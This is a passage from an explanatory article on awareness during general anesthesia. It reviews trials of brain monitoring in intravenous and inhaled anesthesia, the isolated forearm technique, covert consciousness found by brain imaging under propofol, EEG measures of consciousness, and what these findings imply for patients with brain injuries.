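Ekman's study shows how many false alarms a BIS limit can produce. About 8% of the monitored patients, or roughly 400 people, had a high BIS reading lasting at least four minutes during the main part of the anesthetic. Only two patients in the study became aware. Both had readings of 60 or more for at least four minutes, but an anesthesiologist would have had to respond to hundreds of similar episodes to be sure of catching those two.

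### When there is no gas to measure

The case for a brain monitor is stronger in total intravenous anesthesia (TIVA), where gas alarms don't help and a formula like Michigan's depends on what staff have charted. In a Chinese multicenter trial published in 2011, Zhang and colleagues randomized patients having TIVA to BIS-guided anesthesia or routine care. Four of 2,919 patients with BIS (0.14%) had confirmed awareness, compared with 15 of 2,309 without it (0.65%). At those rates, monitoring about 195 patients would prevent one case.

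This is much better evidence for BIS than anything in the Michigan trial, but the Chinese trial, like B-Aware, compared BIS with routine care, so extra vigilance could account for some of the benefit. The BIS group also had 610 more patients than the other group. Equal random assignment would almost never produce a gap that large, so either the investigators intended unequal groups or many more patients dropped out of one than the other. Uneven dropout may have made the groups no longer comparable.

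A separate question is whether TIVA carries a higher risk of awareness than inhaled anesthesia now that brain monitors are common. *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery* (Jhanji, Booth and colleagues, August 2026) reported the VITAL trial, which randomized 2,508 patients aged 50 or older at 49 British hospitals to one method or the other. It found two cases of certain or probable awareness, both with TIVA.

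Two cases are far too few to show that TIVA is riskier. If the risks were equal, both cases would fall in the TIVA group one time in four. The groups also differed in monitoring, with anesthesiologists using a depth monitor in 90.6% of TIVA patients but only 49.5% of those who had gas. VITAL therefore provides little evidence about TIVA without a monitor, which might be more dangerous. The investigators took the two cases as a reason to keep monitoring depth, although the trial did not test whether monitoring helped.

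A much larger American trial, THRIVE, should give a better answer. Avidan leads it with Sachin Kheterpal, a Michigan anesthesiologist who also worked on the Michigan Awareness Control Study. According to its protocol, *Trajectories of Recovery after Intravenous propofol versus inhaled VolatilE anaesthesia (THRIVE)* (2025), the trial will randomize 13,000 patients to TIVA or inhaled anesthesia. One main aim is to find out whether TIVA raises the risk of definite awareness by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Recruitment began in September 2023, and UCSF, a participating hospital, still listed the trial as open to new patients in June 2026.

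An increase of 0.2 percentage points, which the protocol describes as small, would mean one extra case per 500 patients. If the rate with gas is 0.1%, that increase would triple the risk. Suppose that seven patients in each group of 6,500 became aware. The confidence interval would then extend to about 0.11 percentage points in favor of gas. TIVA would pass the trial's test, even though the result would not rule out a doubling of the risk with TIVA. THRIVE also excludes people who report a previous episode of awareness, so its findings may not apply to the patients who seem most likely to have another.

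### Reviews and professional guidance

A 2019 Cochrane review by Lewis and colleagues pooled trials of BIS in adults. BIS cut the odds of awareness by about 64% compared with anesthesia guided by clinical signs such as pulse and blood pressure, but it made no clear difference compared with anesthesia guided by exhaled gas. The odds ratio for the second comparison was 1.13, slightly favoring exhaled-gas guidance, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.26. The reviewers rated the certainty of both findings as low, mainly because so few patients become aware.

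The American Society of Anesthesiologists' 2006 *Practice advisory for intraoperative awareness and brain function monitoring* left anesthesiologists to decide case by case whether to use a brain monitor. The trials since then support that advice for patients who receive gas with a working low-concentration alarm. For total intravenous anesthesia (TIVA), the 2021 monitoring standards of Britain's Association of Anaesthetists recommend an EEG-based monitor whenever the patient also receives a paralyzing drug. The direct evidence for this is weaker than a firm recommendation might suggest, but these patients cannot move to show that they are awake, and a gas alarm cannot warn that their dose is too low.

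## Can anyone tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious?

BAG-RECALL and the Michigan trial counted only awareness that patients later remembered, so a patient who woke, felt the surgeon cutting and then forgot it would have been counted as unaware.

People who are conscious can usually respond to others, perceive their surroundings and remember events later, but anesthetics can separate consciousness and these abilities from one another. Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012) define consciousness as subjective experience, which includes dreams, so a patient who dreams during surgery is conscious but disconnected from the operating room. Anesthesia has to prevent connected consciousness, in which the patient perceives what is going on. It can do this either by removing consciousness or by disconnecting it.

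| Patient | Responds | Conscious | Perceives surroundings | Remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake but paralyzed, and describes it later | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obeys a command, then forgets | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Dreams | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Fully unconscious | No | No | No | No |

### The isolated forearm technique

In the 1970s, Tunstall introduced a way to ask paralyzed patients during the operation whether they are conscious:

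1. The anesthesiologist puts the patient to sleep as usual.
2. A tight cuff on one arm stops blood from reaching the forearm.
3. The anesthesiologist injects the paralyzing drug, which reaches the rest of the body but not that forearm.
4. Someone asks the patient to squeeze their hand.
5. If the patient squeezes, the questioner asks for a second squeeze if the patient is in pain.

The cuff can come off once little of the drug is left in the blood. Small electric shocks to the nerves of each arm then confirm that one hand still works and the other does not.

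In the studies that Sanders and Tononi's group reviewed in 2012, a median of 37% of patients responded. Robert Sanders then led a study of routine practice at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and New Zealand, published as *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017). Staff tested 260 patients just after inserting the breathing tube, and 12 (4.6%) squeezed on command. Five of the 12 squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

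The 4.6% is more than 20 times the rate of remembered awareness in interview studies. It was measured at a single moment when the risk of awareness is high, because inserting the tube is a strong stimulus and the injected drug may be wearing off before the gas has built up. Patients who had breathed anesthetic gas before the tube went in had about one-fifth the odds of responding. The investigators still call their figure conservative, and a test at one moment will miss anyone who wakes later.

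Brain monitors did not separate patients who responded from those who did not very well. Before the breathing tube went in, readings averaged 54 in responders and 42 in non-responders, but the standard deviations were 20 and 14, so the groups overlapped heavily. Many responders would have had readings within the usual target range of 40 to 60, as did one of the B-Aware patients who remembered her surgery.

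A larger study tested only patients aged 18 to 40, because responders in the first study had tended to be young. Of 338 patients, 37 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. This time the investigators also spoke a nonsense sentence, to check whether patients were moving their hands just because they heard a voice. Thirteen patients moved only after the command, and four moved only after the nonsense sentence. If the words made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Some patients probably did understand the command, but since four moved only after nonsense, a single squeeze is not enough to show that a particular patient understood.

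### What a squeeze can and can't prove

Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call the technique the current gold standard for detecting connected consciousness. A patient who squeezes on request has heard and understood the words and chosen a fitting movement. If the patient squeezes again to report pain, they have also answered a question about how they feel.

The anesthesiologist Jaideep Pandit disagrees, arguing in Live Science's *Strange New State of Consciousness Could Exist, Researcher Says* that responders are not conscious in the normal sense because they move only when told to. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* supports that observation, citing a systematic review in which patients consistently failed to move of their own accord to alert staff. Someone fully awake and in pain, with one working hand, would surely use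 it to signal.

But an anesthetic could take away the drive to act while leaving the pain, and then a patient would suffer without trying to tell anyone. Pandit's argument shows that responders are not in an ordinary waking state, but they may still feel pain, and the five who reported it are a good reason to assume that some do.

A patient who doesn't move a hand on command may be unconscious, may be dreaming, or may hear the command and be unable to act on it. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* describes interviews with volunteers after a period of unresponsiveness. Dreams or similar experiences were common, reported by 4 of 11 people given propofol, 5 of 11 given sevoflurane and 15 of 18 given dexmedetomidine. None of them reported perceiving the room. Unresponsiveness was therefore a fair guide to whether they could have experienced surgery,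 even though it was a poor guide to whether they were conscious.

### Preventing the experience or the memory

Anesthesiologists sometimes give benzodiazepines such as midazolam partly so that a patient who wakes up during surgery may not remember it. These drugs interfere with the brain circuits that store new memories. Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, point out that they do not relieve pain and that their effect on wakefulness is harder to predict. A patient could suffer and be unable to report it afterward. The amnesia is also unreliable at the doses usually given before surgery.

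Interviews after surgery can't detect awareness that patients have forgotten. Suppose one drug halves remembered awareness by keeping patients unconscious, and another halves it by erasing their memories. The Brice interview would give the same result for both. Only a test during the operation, such as the isolated forearm technique, could distinguish the two drugs.

The evidence that benzodiazepines prevent even remembered awareness is weak. A 2023 meta-analysis found that they cut the risk by about three-quarters, but rated the certainty of that finding as very low. Nearly three-quarters of the 34 randomized trials had a high risk of bias, and only two used a structured questionnaire such as Brice's.

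In the far larger B-Free trial, twenty North American heart surgery centers alternated every four weeks between avoiding benzodiazepines and giving them routinely. None of the 19,768 patients spontaneously reported awareness, but nobody systematically asked them about it. Guo and colleagues calculate that interviews might have found 80 to 300 cases, while the rate of spontaneous reports in Britain's NAP5 audit would predict about one. Zero reports is therefore close to the expected result, whether or not benzodiazepines affect awareness.

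Guo and colleagues recommend relying on adequate anesthesia rather than amnesia, while keeping benzodiazepines as an option for high-risk patients whose anesthetic can't always be deep enough. That seems right if the aim is to prevent suffering, because amnesia doesn't stop patients from feeling pain at the time. However, there is no evidence so far that patients who respond and then forget develop PTSD.

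### Inverse zombies

Mashour wrote about this problem with the philosopher Eric LaRock before results from either of his large trials were published. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. *Inverse zombies, anesthesia awareness, and the hard problem of unconsciousness* (Mashour and LaRock, 2008) describes the opposite, an "inverse zombie" that is conscious but seems unconscious on every test of its behavior.

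A surgical patient with a breathing tube and a paralyzing drug may also have an opioid that dulls the body's reaction to pain, so a patient who becomes conscious may show no measurable sign of it. Since no monitor can reliably rule this out, Mashour and LaRock concluded that inverse zombies, beings that are conscious but appear not to be, are for practical purposes "known to exist."

The "hard problem of consciousness" is the question of why brain activity comes with experience. Mashour and LaRock's "hard problem of unconsciousness" is the practical question of how to detect experience in someone who appears to have none. They also asked whether staff should watch what they say around unconscious patients, and whether patients should always get enough pain relief in case the anesthetic fails. Both precautions make sense even if awareness is rare, because they have few drawbacks.

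Surgical patients only approximate inverse zombies. A true inverse zombie would be conscious but appear unconscious on every test, while a paralyzed patient can squeeze with a hand kept free of the paralyzing drug or describe the operation the next day. Readers of *Inverse p-zombies*, a LessWrong post with long extracts from the paper, raised this objection. One said that a real inverse zombie would be more like a conscious rock than a sleeper who forgets a dream. Another replied that the patients still qualify if the definition covers only outward behavior, which is enough for the practical problem.

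Mashour and LaRock also considered these patients a real-life counterexample to behaviorism, the view that mental states are nothing more than behavior. The patients do refute its crudest form, since they feel pain and do nothing. But many behaviorists define pain as a tendency to behave in certain ways, and a paralyzed patient still has that tendency. If one arm is free of the drug, the patient may move that hand. A better counterexample would be someone who is conscious and not paralyzed but still doesn't respond.

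### A volunteer who imagined playing tennis

Mashour's group may have found a person who was conscious but unresponsive during a brain-imaging study. In *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol*, Huang, Vlisides and colleagues (2018) scanned five healthy volunteers with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They raised the dose of propofol in five-minute steps, then stopped the drug and let the volunteers recover. Throughout, they asked the volunteers to imagine playing tennis, finding their way around a place or squeezing a ball, and to actually squeeze one. None of them received a paralyzing drug.

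At higher doses the volunteers stopped squeezing. When the investigators asked one of the five to imagine playing tennis or squeezing, brain areas that plan movement still became active in step with the instructions. The investigators estimated that a false positive as strong as his tennis result had about a one in a thousand chance of occurring. His response to the navigation task was slower, peaking 17 to 24 seconds after the instruction, so his mind was probably not working normally. He remembered none of this afterwards.

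Huang and colleagues call this covert consciousness, meaning experience without any outward response. They doubt that the activity was an automatic reaction to words like "tennis," because it doesn't appear in awake people who hear such instructions without following them. That is good evidence, although a sedated brain might react differently from an awake one, and the volunteer could not later confirm the experience. If they are right, the forearm technique would have missed his consciousness, since his hands were not paralyzed and he still didn't squeeze.

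The study was designed only to find out whether this can happen, so one in five is not an estimate of how common it is. The other four volunteers may have been unconscious, or conscious but not imagining anything.

### Does any brain measure work for an individual?

Scanning patients during surgery is impractical, so Mashour's group has also looked for signs of consciousness in the EEG. One candidate is feedback connectivity, a measure of how well activity at the front of the brain predicts activity further back a moment later. Lee and colleagues (2013) compared surgical patients before and after they lost consciousness with ketamine (30 patients), propofol (9) or sevoflurane (9). Feedback connectivity fell with all three drugs. This was promising because ketamine affects the brain very differently from the other two, so the change might reflect unconsciousness itself rather than the effects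 of one type of drug.

With ketamine, though, the measure fell by only about a quarter on average, less than it ordinarily varies between patients. Many awake patients would have scored lower than the average anesthetized patient. A measure can differ clearly between groups, as this one did, and still be of little use for deciding whether a particular person is conscious.

Two 2019 studies from the group found another problem with using brain connectivity as a sign of anesthesia. Li and colleagues gave 30 volunteers isoflurane for three hours at 1.3 MAC, well above the usual dose for unconsciousness. Their brain connectivity kept switching between several patterns even though the dose stayed the same. Vlisides and colleagues recorded brain activity in 53 patients during surgery and found that front-to-back connectivity in the alpha band, a range of medium-speed waves, did not differ significantly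 from its level before anesthesia. They concluded that no single connectivity measure was likely to be a reliable sign of surgical anesthesia.

Ketamine also shows why detecting consciousness would not be enough. According to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026), the complexity of brain activity can stay near waking levels in people who have stopped responding to the outside world. They may be having the vivid dreams ketamine is known for. An anesthesiologist who gave more drug whenever a monitor detected consciousness would give it to many patients who were in no danger of experiencing the surgery. Chauhan and Khan also note that adding ketamine can raise the BIS without bringing the patient closer to waking, and that connectivity and complexity measures still need testing in clinical practice.

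More recent work from Michigan has moved away from a single scale. *Functional geometry of the cortex encodes dimensions of consciousness* (2023) uses scans of 26 volunteers under propofol, along with other data, to describe three dimensions: awareness, the organization of the senses and how readily the cortex can be aroused. Different conditions disrupt different dimensions. This description fits the evidence better than a scale from 0 to 100, but anesthesiologists cannot yet act on it.

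Anesthesiologists currently have no brain measure that reliably shows whether a patient is conscious during surgery. Better recordings alone may not change that, because researchers can only check a new measure against people whose state they already know. They mostly learn that state from people's responses or memories, which a covertly conscious patient lacks.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a mental state conscious. Mehta and Mashour argued in 2013 that anesthesia research favors theories on which a perception is conscious when the person can use it to act and form beliefs. Gennaro (2018), in *Anesthesia and Consciousness*, replied that the same findings fit at least as well with a rival theory, on which a mental state is conscious only if the person also has a thought about that state. Until researchers agree on what consciousness requires, they will also disagree about which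 brain signals count as evidence of it.

### Language processing under anesthesia

A 2026 study in *Nature* makes brain activity even harder to interpret. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* describes how Katlowitz, Sheth, Hayden and colleagues recorded hundreds of single neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, during epilepsy surgery under general anesthesia. The neurons distinguished an occasional odd tone from a repeated one, and did so better over time. When the researchers played short stories, the pattern of firing differed between nouns, verbs and adjectives and predicted upcoming words. *Scientists Discovered Something Unsettling About Your Brain Under Anesthesia* (Prada, 2026) reports that none of the seven patients remembered the sounds.

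The researchers concluded that understanding language does not require consciousness. This assumes that their patients were unconscious. The patients' lack of memory is weak evidence of that, since none of the patients questioned in Sanders's six-hospital study remembered anything either. Still, most patients under a full anesthetic probably are unconscious, so the conclusion is more likely right than wrong. Their study covered only one type of anesthesia and one brain region.

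If the conclusion is right, doctors can't treat a brain's response to speech as proof that someone is listening. The Michigan volunteer's brain activity is stronger evidence, because he had to remember the task and carry it out in his imagination as well as process the words.

### What carries over to brain injury

The tennis task came from research on brain injury. In 2006, Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state while asking her to imagine playing tennis and walking through her home. Her brain activity matched that of healthy people doing the same. Later studies, some using EEG, found other patients who could follow instructions in this way.

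The Michigan experiment supports that approach in one important respect. Some researchers had suspected that such patients can't move because the injury has cut the connections that carry out movement. Huang's volunteer had no injury, so someone without such damage can also follow an instruction mentally while failing to follow it physically. Negative results call for the same caution, because a patient who shows no response in the scanner may be deaf, unable to understand speech, asleep or too confused to keep to the task, and may still be conscious.

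The 4.6% and 11% from the forearm studies come from people with healthy brains in the minutes after they received a drug, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people with severe brain injuries are conscious. Injuries also differ between patients and may destroy the brain areas that a test relies on. Researchers can scan a volunteer awake first for comparison, but patients have usually had no such scan before their injury.

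Mashour and Avidan helped test one approach to this problem. Blain-Moraes, Boshra and colleagues (2016), in *Normal Brain Response to Propofol in Advance of Recovery*, gave propofol to a patient diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the newer name for the vegetative state, and recorded the EEG before, during and after. They reasoned that a brain capable of consciousness should change under an anesthetic and then change back, so each patient serves as their own comparison. This patient's brain responded normally, and the patient later recovered. One case can't show whether the test predicts recovery, and a patient who recovers after the test may not have been conscious during it.
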